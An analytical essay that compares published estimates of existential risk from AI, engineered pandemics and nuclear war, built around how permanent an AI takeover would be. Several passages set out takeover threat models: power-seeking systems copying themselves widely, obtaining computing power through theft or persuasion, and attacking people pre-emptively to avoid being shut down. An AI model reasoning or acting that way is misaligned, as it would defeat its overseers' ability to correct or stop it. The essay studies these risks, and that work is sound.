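Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. Fodor's main doubt is about the first. He argues that a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people, directly or indirectly, and that the properties it would need tend to work against each other. He also thinks that very few groups want to kill everyone, and that they would struggle to test such a weapon without attracting attention. Ord stresses that wider access to biotechnology helps attackers, but Fodor replies that it also helps the much larger number of people working to detect and cure disease.

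Fodor gives a 50% chance that someone this century builds an AI system able to outperform humans at essentially everything. He then gives a 10% chance to each of three further steps: the system gains the power to take over, it has a reason to do so, and it causes extinction or keeps control permanently. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2,000.

He therefore ranks the risks in the same order as Ord, but with a much wider gap. On his figures, the risk from AI is 250 times the risk from pandemics, compared with 3 times on Ord's. Even if he were certain that an extinction-level pathogen was possible, his estimate of pandemic risk would rise only to 1 in 5,000, still below his estimate for AI.

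The comparison somewhat understates the relative risk from pandemics. Fodor counts only extinction from a pandemic, but for AI he also counts a permanent loss of control with survivors. A consistent comparison would include unrecoverable collapse after a pandemic. His estimates for the last two stages may also be too optimistic, because a disease that had defeated public health measures in every major country would probably be unusually hard to treat as well. If the chance of medical failure at that point were 50%, the pandemic risk would be five times as high. Neither correction comes near a factor of 250 unless collapse is far more likely than extinction.

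Readers who are unsure whom to believe can average the two sets of estimates, and the gap stays close to Ord's even if they give his figures little weight. With 90% weight on Fodor's figures and 10% on Ord's, the average risk is about 0.33% for pandemics and 1.05% for AI. The AI risk is again about three times as large, because Ord's figures are so much larger than Fodor's that they supply nearly all of both averages.

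The most detailed replies to Fodor's essay were about AI. A commenter named Rohin welcomed the explicit reasoning but strongly disagreed with the AI estimate. Using Fodor's stages, he estimated the risk at about 1%, below Ord's figure for pandemics. He then objected that the stages describe a single system taking over, because he thought many systems were more likely to take over together. For that scenario, he estimated the risk at about 8%.

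Fodor and Rohin disagree most about whether an AI takeover would be permanent. Fodor gives a 10% chance that AI systems which had taken over would keep control for good or cause extinction, since their goals might change over time. Rohin gives 99%, because he sees little reason to hope that systems misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later change their goals.

Neither the essay nor Rohin's reply ranks pandemics first. But someone who accepts Fodor's case on AI and Ord's on pandemics would put the risk from AI at 0.05% and the risk from pandemics at 3.3%, which is 67 times as high.

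## How permanent an AI catastrophe would have to be

Fodor estimates the AI permanence factor, q, at 10%, and Rohin estimates it at 99%. Ord never gave a value for q, but the gap ratios imply that it would have to fall by a factor of 3 for AI risk to match the risk from engineered pandemics, and by a factor of 100 to match the risk from nuclear war.

The table shows what this means for four possible starting values. The chance of disempowerment, d, is Ord's 10% divided by q.

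| Starting q | Implied d | Break-even q against pandemics | Break-even q against nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 10.5% | 32% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 7% | 0.2% |

A starting value below 20% would contradict Ord's other figures, because he gives a 50% chance that someone will create systems more intelligent than humanity, and d can't exceed that chance.

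If d is 10.5%, Fodor's 10% for q lowers the risk from AI to about 1%. Pandemics would then be the largest risk, at three times the risk from AI, but AI would still be ten times as dangerous as nuclear war. AI would match nuclear war only if more than 99 in 100 AI takeovers were reversed or left humanity with a future worth having.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a number for part of q. Carlsmith divided the argument for AI risk into six premises about what happens by 2070 and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

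| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
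| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has doubts throughout the argument. He thinks many valuable tasks might not need systems that plan, and that training might remove most of the tendency to seek power. He also expects early failures to serve as warnings. Because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, he thinks that even after damage on that scale, humanity would more likely than not avoid a complete loss of control.

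Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. For his total to match Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, the probability of the last premise would have to fall from 95% to 3.3% ÷ 5.4%, or about 62%. To match Ord's figure for nuclear war, it would have to fall to about 2%. The drop to 62% is much smaller than the drop to 32% needed on Ord's figures, because Carlsmith's total is about half of Ord's.

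But Carlsmith's estimate covers the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, while Ord's cover a century. At a constant annual rate, Ord's pandemic figure comes to about 1.6% over 49 years and his nuclear figure to about 0.05%. The break-even values for the last premise then drop to 30% and 0.9%, close to those on Ord's figures. Extending Carlsmith's estimate to a century would also match the periods, but he said only that later dates would raise his numbers, not by how much.

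Carlsmith's scope also differs in that he counts only systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives. He leaves out AI that hands power to the wrong people, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. A wider definition would raise the AI risk and lower the break-even values further.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new probabilities for the premises. If he still gave 95% to the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, his estimate implies a chance of such disempowerment above 10.5%. The probability of the last premise would then have to fall below 32% for the AI estimate to match Ord's published pandemic figure, or below 16% if both estimates covered the same period. To match his nuclear war figure, it would have to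 fall below 0.95%, or below 0.5% over the same period.

All these figures are sensitive to their assumptions. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. At 1%, AI already ranks below pandemics, without any change in how permanent an AI catastrophe is assumed to be.

### What the 95% measures

The 95% is Carlsmith's confidence that a permanent loss of human control would be very bad. His doubts about whether the loss would last are part of the 40% he gives the fifth premise, which includes the word "permanently". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which builds on his argument, also treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

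The permanence factor includes both:

q = (chance that the loss is permanent) × (chance that a permanent loss is an existential catastrophe)

Carlsmith didn't split his 40% into parts, but suppose, for illustration, that it combines a 50% chance that humanity loses control at all with an 80% chance that the loss is permanent. Then q is 80% × 95%, or 76%, and d is 6.8%. The break-even q against Ord's century figure for pandemics becomes 49%, but q still has to fall by about a third to reach it, and the existential risk is still 5.1%.

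A reader can therefore argue for a lower q either because humanity would regain control or because a future under AI would still be valuable, but these arguments need very different evidence.

### Why control might be lost for good

An AI system that seeks power for some purpose has a reason to stop humans from taking it back. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but, as Carlsmith points out, it doesn't actively resist cleanup. If survivors of a nuclear winter lose a crop, they can try again the next year, and their first attempt won't have made the cold any worse. A failed revolt against AI systems would show those systems who their opponents are and how they operate, which would help the systems prepare for the next one.

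Carlsmith gives several reasons such systems might be hard to defeat. A system might have made so many copies of itself that humans could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. In a war, biological weapons might not affect AI systems, and the systems might have no known location that anyone could threaten to strike in retaliation.

Occupied countries have often depended on foreign armies to free them, but Carlsmith's fifth premise is that nearly all of humanity would be disempowered, which would leave no free government able to intervene.

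Conflict among the AI systems would not necessarily help humans either. Carlsmith compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which have no power over their future even though no single person or institution rules the world. Humans constantly fight each other, but chimpanzees have gained nothing from it.

### How humanity might regain it

These arguments are strongest if the AI systems can manage without people. Carlsmith notes that factories, laboratories and power grids are easier for AI to control if they are automated, and that the world's infrastructure is mostly designed for humans. When he wrote his report, a plant that makes advanced chips cost billions of dollars. If AI systems took control before they could run and repair this infrastructure themselves, they would still need human workers, who could sabotage the machines or refuse to co-operate.

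Humans might also keep some power from the start. Carlsmith considers cases where people can't remove a misaligned system, or won't accept the consequences of doing so, and reach a compromise with it. He doubts the compromise would last, because a system with long-term goals would still gain from more power and would have many chances to take it. Even so, he expects humans to bargain and trade with misaligned systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful, and finds this somewhat reassuring.

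Counting such a compromise as disempowerment would raise d and lower q, but the existential risk would stay the same, as it would with a wider definition of nuclear war.

A simple model shows how good the chances of recovery would have to be. Let g be the chance each year that people regain control, and k the chance each year that AI systems make their control unbreakable. If both stay constant and one must eventually happen, the chance that the loss is permanent is

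k ÷ (g + k)

Suppose every takeover is assumed to be permanent and 95% of permanent takeovers are existential catastrophes, so q is 95%. For q to fall to 32%, the chance that a takeover is permanent must fall to a third. That requires g to be twice k, so that in any year humanity is twice as likely to win back control as to lose its last chance of doing so. To match nuclear war, g must be 99 times k.

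The first condition isn't absurd if the systems that take over are fairly weak and depend on human workers. But g would probably not stay constant, because the systems could use their time in power to automate the economy and build defences. The ratio of 99 is very hard to believe against an opponent trying to stay in power. It would be more plausible if most takeovers were accidents that the AI systems had no interest in defending, but Carlsmith's argument is about systems that seek power.

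### Whether rule by AI would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith admits he had not thought very much about his last premise. He defines an existential catastrophe, loosely following Ord, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Permanent rule by AI might not qualify if the systems were conscious and happy, shared some human values or came to recognise what is right as they became more intelligent.

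He doubts that intelligence alone would lead to good values. If you program an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, and that some of them may deserve political rights. But he thinks humanity should choose this knowingly and not have it imposed by systems it has lost control of.

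Ord's definition leaves some room for a good outcome even if humans lose control to AI. Carlsmith quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord extends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. If AI systems counted as moral agents and built a flourishing civilisation, one could argue that humanity's potential, in this wider sense, had survived.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to the six premises. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gave the last premise 50%. He argued that people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible goals and would probably win, so the systems that do take over are likely to be only slightly misaligned. Such a system might, for example, maximise economic output but neglect opera. He compared the typical result to a victory for a political party one dislikes.

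He also thought AI systems might have better values than humans. Evolution is a crude process, but it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he saw no clear reason why training an AI system should turn out differently. So he halved his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Carlsmith replied that in most cases where humans lose control, they will have badly wanted to keep it and failed. He thought very few sets of values would produce a good future if a powerful system pursued them to the extreme. A system could produce a bad future by being indifferent to what people care about, without being evil. He doubted that training a system to maximise clicks on a website would give it anything like human morality.

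Carlsmith is more convincing here, partly because Aschenbrenner may have counted one of his doubts twice. Aschenbrenner says his 20% for the fifth premise mostly counts catastrophic takeovers, so it already excludes most cases of slight misalignment. His 50% for the last premise therefore has to come mainly from the hope that AI systems will have better values, and the comparison with evolution only weakly supports that hope.

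A group of superforecasters was even more doubtful about the last premise. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports forecasts that the company Good Judgment collected. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Their median was 40% for the last premise and 5% for the fifth, compared with Carlsmith's own 95% and 40%.

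If Carlsmith kept his first five premises but accepted the superforecasters' 40% for the sixth, his estimate would fall to 2.2%. That is below Ord's 3.3% for pandemics over a century, but above the 1.6% that Ord's figure implies for the shorter period Carlsmith considers. Carlsmith was not inclined to defer to the superforecasters on this premise, because he considers it largely a matter of ethics. That seems fair, because two people could agree about every future event and still disagree about whether a world run by contented machines would be a tragedy. A good record of predicting elections and wars is therefore little evidence of good judgment on that question.

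The next table compares the answers of everyone who gave a usable probability for all six premises. The third column is the product of each person's first five probabilities. The last two columns show what the sixth probability would have to be for the risk to match Ord's figures for the century.

| Who | Last premise | Permanent disempowerment by 2070 | Needed to match pandemics | Needed to match nuclear war |
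|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 98% | 44% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Eli Lifland | 95% | 32% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Ben Levinstein | 90% | 13% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Neel Nanda | 98% | 9% | 36% | 1.1% |
| Carlsmith | 95% | 5.4% | 62% | 1.8% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 4.4% | 76% | 2.3% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 70% | 3.2% | over 100% | 3.1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 50% | 1.0% | over 100% | 10% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 75% | 0.5% | over 100% | 19% |
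| Superforecasters (medians) | 40% | 0.5% | over 100% | 19% |
| David Thorstad | 98% | 0.00002% | over 100% | over 100% |

Where the needed value is over 100%, AI ranks below the other risk even if permanent disempowerment is certain to be a catastrophe. The last premise barely affects the order in most rows. The probabilities reviewers give it range only from 40% to 98%, while their estimates of permanent disempowerment differ by a factor of about two million, or still more than 80 without Thorstad.

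Tarsney is the exception. He thought it plausible that, in some of these scenarios, humans ought to have given the AI systems power anyway. He gave the last premise 80%, only slightly above the 76% at which AI and pandemics would be equal risks, so if he were slightly more sympathetic to the AI systems, he would rank pandemics above AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises may understate the risk that some of these people believe in. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, above the 43% that his six answers imply. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their medians. Forecasters may be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, or may forget that each premise assumes the earlier ones have come true.

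### Christiano's separate figures

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate estimates for an AI takeover and for an irreversibly bad future. He put the chance of a takeover at 22%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* splits that figure into 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for more advanced systems that AI later builds.

He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46% consists of the whole 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways (such as more destructive wars or terrorism), and 15% for other permanent mistakes (such as creating a dystopia or making unwise commitments). Dividing 22% by 46% therefore gives the share of these bad futures that involve a takeover, which is a little under half, and not q.

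Christiano counts all 22 points of takeover risk toward the 46%, which in effect sets q at 100%, even though he expects many takeovers to leave most people alive. His takeover risk would match Ord's pandemic figure if q were 15%, and the nuclear figure if q were about 0.5%.

Even if every takeover were reversed, the other 24 points would remain. If they all count as AI risk, no value of q can bring AI down to the level of pandemics, although some of the deaths from war and terrorism could equally be counted under nuclear weapons or pandemics. Christiano warned that his numbers change from day to day, and that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% the next. That much variation would not close the gap between 22% and Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war.

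### Fewer takeovers or shorter ones

Many reasons for optimism about AI lower the chance of disempowerment, d, but leave q unchanged. Aschenbrenner argued that rival countries and companies would keep a dangerous system in check, that specialised AI would defend against hacking, and that governments could control the supply of computer chips. He suggested that if a system started to cause havoc, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and missiles could destroy the system's data centres.

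This only works while humans still command the navy, so it might help prevent a takeover but gives little reason to think one could be reversed. Carlsmith also doubted that it would work so smoothly, since a system needs much less computing power once it has been trained, and it could buy or steal what it needs or persuade people to provide it. Aschenbrenner gave the fifth premise 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. With the last premise still at 95%, that change alone would lower Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 2.6%, which is below Ord's estimate for pandemics over the century.

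People contained some AI agent incidents in 2026, such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents are also evidence about d, and they show little about whether humanity could recover after losing control.

If d were lower, q would not have to fall as far for the other risks to match AI. Suppose Ord's 10% for AI consists of a d of 10.5% and a q of 95%. If better defences halved d, the risk from AI would fall to 5%. Pandemics would then match it if q fell to 63%, rather than the 32% needed at the original d. For nuclear war to match it, q would still have to fall to about 2%.

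## The same calculation with tournament and survey forecasts

Ord's figures are one person's judgement, and he gave no non-recovery probability for pandemics and no permanence factor for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, participants gave separate forecasts of catastrophe and extinction for each risk. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of the missing factor.

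### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online with others of their own type. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts, and the combined group debated the questions again before making new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for good written arguments.

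Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses whether this leads forecasters to give low probabilities. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts and scored well if those predictions were close. This method rewards accurate forecasts only if the group as a whole is roughly right.

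Superforecasters scored better than experts, but Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, points out that they did so by predicting other superforecasters' forecasts more accurately. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their scores may be weak evidence of how accurately they forecast extinction.

In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The implied c in the tables below is extinction risk divided by catastrophe risk. It is narrower than the c in earlier sections because it omits collapses from which the survivors never recover.

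### Nuclear war as the closer rival

The table shows the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, with gap ratios based on extinction.

| Risk | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied c | Break-even c against AI | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | – | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 5 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.25% | 47.5% | 38 |

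The superforecasters put nuclear war much closer to AI than pandemics are, while Ord does the reverse, with a gap ratio of 3 for pandemics and 100 for nuclear war. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. They gave AI the higher extinction risk only because they expected a larger share of AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone.

Ord's estimate for nuclear war is only about a third higher than the superforecasters', and his 2% for c is close to their implied 1.9%. But his AI estimate is 26 times theirs, and his pandemic estimate is over 300 times theirs. Part of the difference comes from his longer period and broader definition.

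For AI to match nuclear war, the implied probability of extinction given an AI catastrophe would have to drop from 18% to 3.5%. Some superforecasters already argued against extinction because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would gain little from the effort of killing them. But others thought a system might attack pre-emptively to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need to survive.

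A break-even c of 9.5% for nuclear war easily passes the ceiling test, but it would require almost one in ten wars that killed over 800 million people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Oman's estimate for a severe nuclear winter was at most 1 in 10,000, and even the superforecasters' current 1.9% is nearly 200 times that. The forecasters' debates explain some of the difference. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. A gap ratio of 5 therefore looks easier to close than the evidence on nuclear winter suggests.

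The 20% of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the AI extinction risk at 0.088%. It would be unfair to compare this with the whole group's 0.074% for nuclear war, because participants with high scores also tended to give lower estimates for the other risks. Their nuclear forecast was probably below 0.074% too.

After the tournament, the participants divided an imaginary $50 billion among the risks, assuming that nobody was spending anything on them. Superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI. When they divided an extra $10,000 on top of real-world spending, they gave AI the most, perhaps because they thought it was underfunded.

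### What the specialists expected

The specialists in each field gave higher numbers, and their answers restore Ord's order.

| Risk and number of specialists | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied c | Break-even c against AI | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (about 30) | 12% | 3% | 25% | – | – |
| Nuclear weapons (13) | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 37.5% | 5.5 |
| Engineered pathogens (7) | 3% | 1% | 33% | 100% | 3 |

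The gap ratio for engineered pathogens is 3, the same as Ord's. More pessimism about recovery could close the gap only if every catastrophe of this kind ended in extinction. The biology specialists also gave a 10.25% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. Under that wider definition of catastrophe, c would have to rise from just under 10% to 29% to close the gap.

The conditional probability for AI would have to drop from 25% to 4.6% for AI to match nuclear war, or to 8.3% for it to match engineered pathogens.

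Comparing the two tables shows where experts and superforecasters disagree. The next table divides each expert figure by the superforecasters' figure.

| Risk | Difference in catastrophe risk | Difference in implied c | Difference in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 times | 3.7 times | 7 times |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.75 times | 27 times | 100 times |

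They disagree mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen, whereas their disagreement about engineered pathogens is mostly over whether a pathogen catastrophe would kill everyone. Evidence about whether a catastrophe could reach isolated populations might therefore settle much of the disagreement about pathogens but little of that about AI.

The figures for pathogens are also the least reliable. The Institute left catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because discussing them might have given someone dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Fourteen biology specialists, eight of them graduate students, completed the first survey, and only seven completed the second. Williams and the Institute expected them to be more worried than typical biosecurity specialists because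 they were recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk.

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by about a factor of ten between the two surveys, so their first answer must have been roughly 0.1%. That is slightly above their final figure for nuclear war and about a quarter of their figure for AI. The finding that nuclear war comes closer to AI than engineered pathogens do depends on that change, which participants made without debating the question in the tournament.

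*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* ranks biological threats last, which is hard to reconcile with the specialists' medians of 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. That ranking may hold for all the experts together, if those from other fields gave pathogens much lower estimates.

Each row of the specialists' table also comes from different people, who may worry most about the danger they study. The nuclear specialists and the experts from other fields both gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but the other experts put extinction at 0.19%, which implies a c of 2.4% instead of 6.9%. Using their figure would raise the gap between AI and nuclear war from 5.5 to 16. People who study existential risk in general put extinction at 0.7%, which would lower the gap to about 4.

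### How the deadline changes the order

Participants also made forecasts for 2030 and 2050. For the earliest date, AI was not in first place.

| Extinction by | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, specialists | Nuclear, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear extinction was ten times as likely as AI extinction by 2030, while the specialists' median forecasts for the two were equal. For 2050, both groups thought AI extinction was more likely. Someone who cares only about this decade could rank nuclear war first using the superforecasters' figures unchanged. But the superforecasters made those forecasts in 2022, and their low AI figure for 2030 partly reflected how slowly they expected AI to advance.

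The implied c for nuclear war also depends on the deadline. For the superforecasters, it rises from 0.2% in 2030 to about 0.5% in 2050 and 1.9% in 2100. One reason may be that a war in 2029 could kill a tenth of humanity before the first deadline, while the famine that followed might not kill everyone else until after it. Some forecasters may also have expected later weapons to be more destructive. Using the 2030 value of c with the 2100 hazard would understate the nuclear risk by a factor of about nine.

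### The 2008 Oxford survey

Before the XPT, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) also asked one group about all three risks. For their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, people attending a conference in Oxford guessed the chance that each danger would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100.

| Risk | At least a billion dead | Extinction | Implied c | Break-even c against AI | Gap ratio |
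|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 100% | – | – |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

The two break-even values are equal because participants considered a billion deaths equally likely from nuclear war and from an engineered pandemic. Pandemics need a smaller increase to reach that value, since their c starts at twice the nuclear value. AI would have to fall from 100% to 40% to match pandemics, or to 20% to match nuclear war.

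Taken literally, the AI row means that any AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Individual participants may not have believed that, because medians can be equal even when individual answers differ. If the threshold is a million deaths instead, the conditional probability for AI drops to 50%, and the break-even c for nuclear war drops to 17%.

The participants' AI extinction estimate was 13 times that of the XPT superforecasters, but the nuclear gap ratio was about 5 for both groups and close to 5 for the XPT specialists. This agreement may be partly luck, since the three groups disagreed widely about c.

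Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some participants may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero, which would make the published medians too high. Participants also gave weapons based on molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as they gave AI. Few later forecasts support that, which suggests that a ranking from a specialist conference can become outdated.

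### Metaculus and a question about the conditional itself

Metaculus users have answered similar questions since 2018. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) gives their forecasts for June 2022, and an update gives those for September 2023. In these questions, a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and near extinction also requires the population to fall by at least 95% within 25 years. Near extinction could therefore leave up to about 400 million people alive, which makes the threshold much easier to meet than the XPT's.

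| Risk and date | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 | Implied c | Break-even c against AI | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% | – | – |
| Nuclear war, 2022 | 1.87% | 0.06% | 3.2% | 83% | 26 |
| Biotechnology, 2022 | 2.21% | 0.07% | 3.2% | 71% | 22 |
| AI, 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% | – | – |
| Nuclear war, 2023 | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2.1% | 119% | 57 |
| Biotechnology, 2023 | 1.52% | 0.07% | 4.6% | 223% | 48 |

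In June 2022, nuclear war and engineered pandemics could each in principle have matched AI through a higher c. Fifteen months later neither could, mainly because the forecasts for AI had doubled. ChatGPT was released between the two dates. The evidence on whether people would survive a war or a pandemic had hardly changed, so a break-even value of c can become impossible without new evidence about recovery.

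In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters directly estimate the chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. By November 2025, 196 forecasters had put it at 5%, more than double the 2.1% from the 2023 table. The difference may come from the date, the mix of forecasters or the way Metaculus combines their answers.

Two more questions help put the 5% in context. Forecasters gave Metaculus a 22% chance in June 2025 that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to nuclear war. In October 2024, forecasters answering Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, gave a 35% chance that it would be due to an AI failure. Let G be the chance of any global catastrophe. The chance of near extinction from nuclear war is then G × 22% × 5%, and the chance from AI is G × 35% × the AI conditional. The two are equal when

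AI conditional = (22% × 5%) ÷ 35% ≈ 3.1%

G cancels, so this calculation doesn't require knowing how likely a global catastrophe is. If the AI conditional stays at 55%, c would have to rise from 5% to about 88% for nuclear war to match AI. These values are approximate because the forecasts come from different dates and more than one catastrophe could happen.

One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy on extinction questions is always to give the lowest possible number, since anyone who is wrong will not be around to lose points. In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, another user replied that a forecaster had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being alive in 2100, still on Metaculus and still interested in the points. With odds that low, even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the incentive to guess low, but points also give forecasters almost no reason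 to think hard about the answer.

### Very small percentages

Extinction forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a public survey run alongside the XPT, asking for odds such as 1 in 10,000 instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an Institute staff member thought this mattered less for the tournament, because the experts had usually considered the risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could change the results enormously.

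If the wording changed all the extinction forecasts by the same factor, the gap ratios would stay the same, and the implied c and the break-even c would shrink together. But if people think of nuclear extinction as a remote chance and AI extinction as an ordinary political forecast, the wording could affect one forecast more than the other and change their order.

Dividing one median by another causes a further problem. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

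| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Their own c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Second | 4% | 0.04% | 1% |
| Third | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 4% | 0.1% | 1% |

Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives 2.5%, but none of the three forecasters believes that figure, and the median of their own conditional probabilities is 1%. The XPT's implied values could be too high or too low for the same reason, so small differences between them mean little. The gap ratios avoid this division because they compare extinction forecasts directly, although they are still ratios of medians.

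### Catastrophes with survivors

The XPT's extinction questions leave out unrecoverable collapse, and counting it could bring nuclear war's risk closer to AI's. On the superforecasters' figures, the two would match if another 7.6% of nuclear catastrophes left more than 5,000 survivors who never rebuilt. That share is within the range of opinions about recovery, but well above what Rodriguez's estimates suggest for most wars.

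The questions also leave out AI takeovers that kill less than a tenth of humanity. If AI systems took permanent control in this way, it would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the XPT's definitions, but Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe. The implied 18% and 25% for AI are therefore estimates of how often a very deadly AI disaster would kill nearly everyone, rather than estimates of q. Someone could accept either figure and still think that almost every AI takeover would be permanent.

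Suppose AI takeovers that leave survivors add one percentage point to the superforecasters' AI risk, making it 1.38%. The break-even c for nuclear war then rises from 9.5% to about 35%, and engineered pathogens can no longer match AI even if civilization never recovers from any such catastrophe. One point is small compared with Ord's 10% estimate for AI. Counting both these takeovers and permanent collapse would therefore probably widen AI's lead, unless permanent collapse after a nuclear war is much more likely than the research on recovery indicates.

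### How accurate the forecasters have been

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that superforecasters and experts did not change each other's views much in four months of argument, despite prizes for persuasion, so the debate did not settle which group to believe. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-term forecasts but ordinary short-term ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

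About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea of extinction this century.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and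 experts 24.6%.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, although the result above seems to favour the experts. Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A reader therefore can't use these results to choose between 0.38% and 3% as the probability of extinction from AI.

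The results do justify more confidence that advanced AI will arrive within the century, and a follow-up survey shows how that would affect the ranking. Participants estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports the definition of AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, or an equally profound transformation. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the AI specialists, it rose from 2% to 6%.

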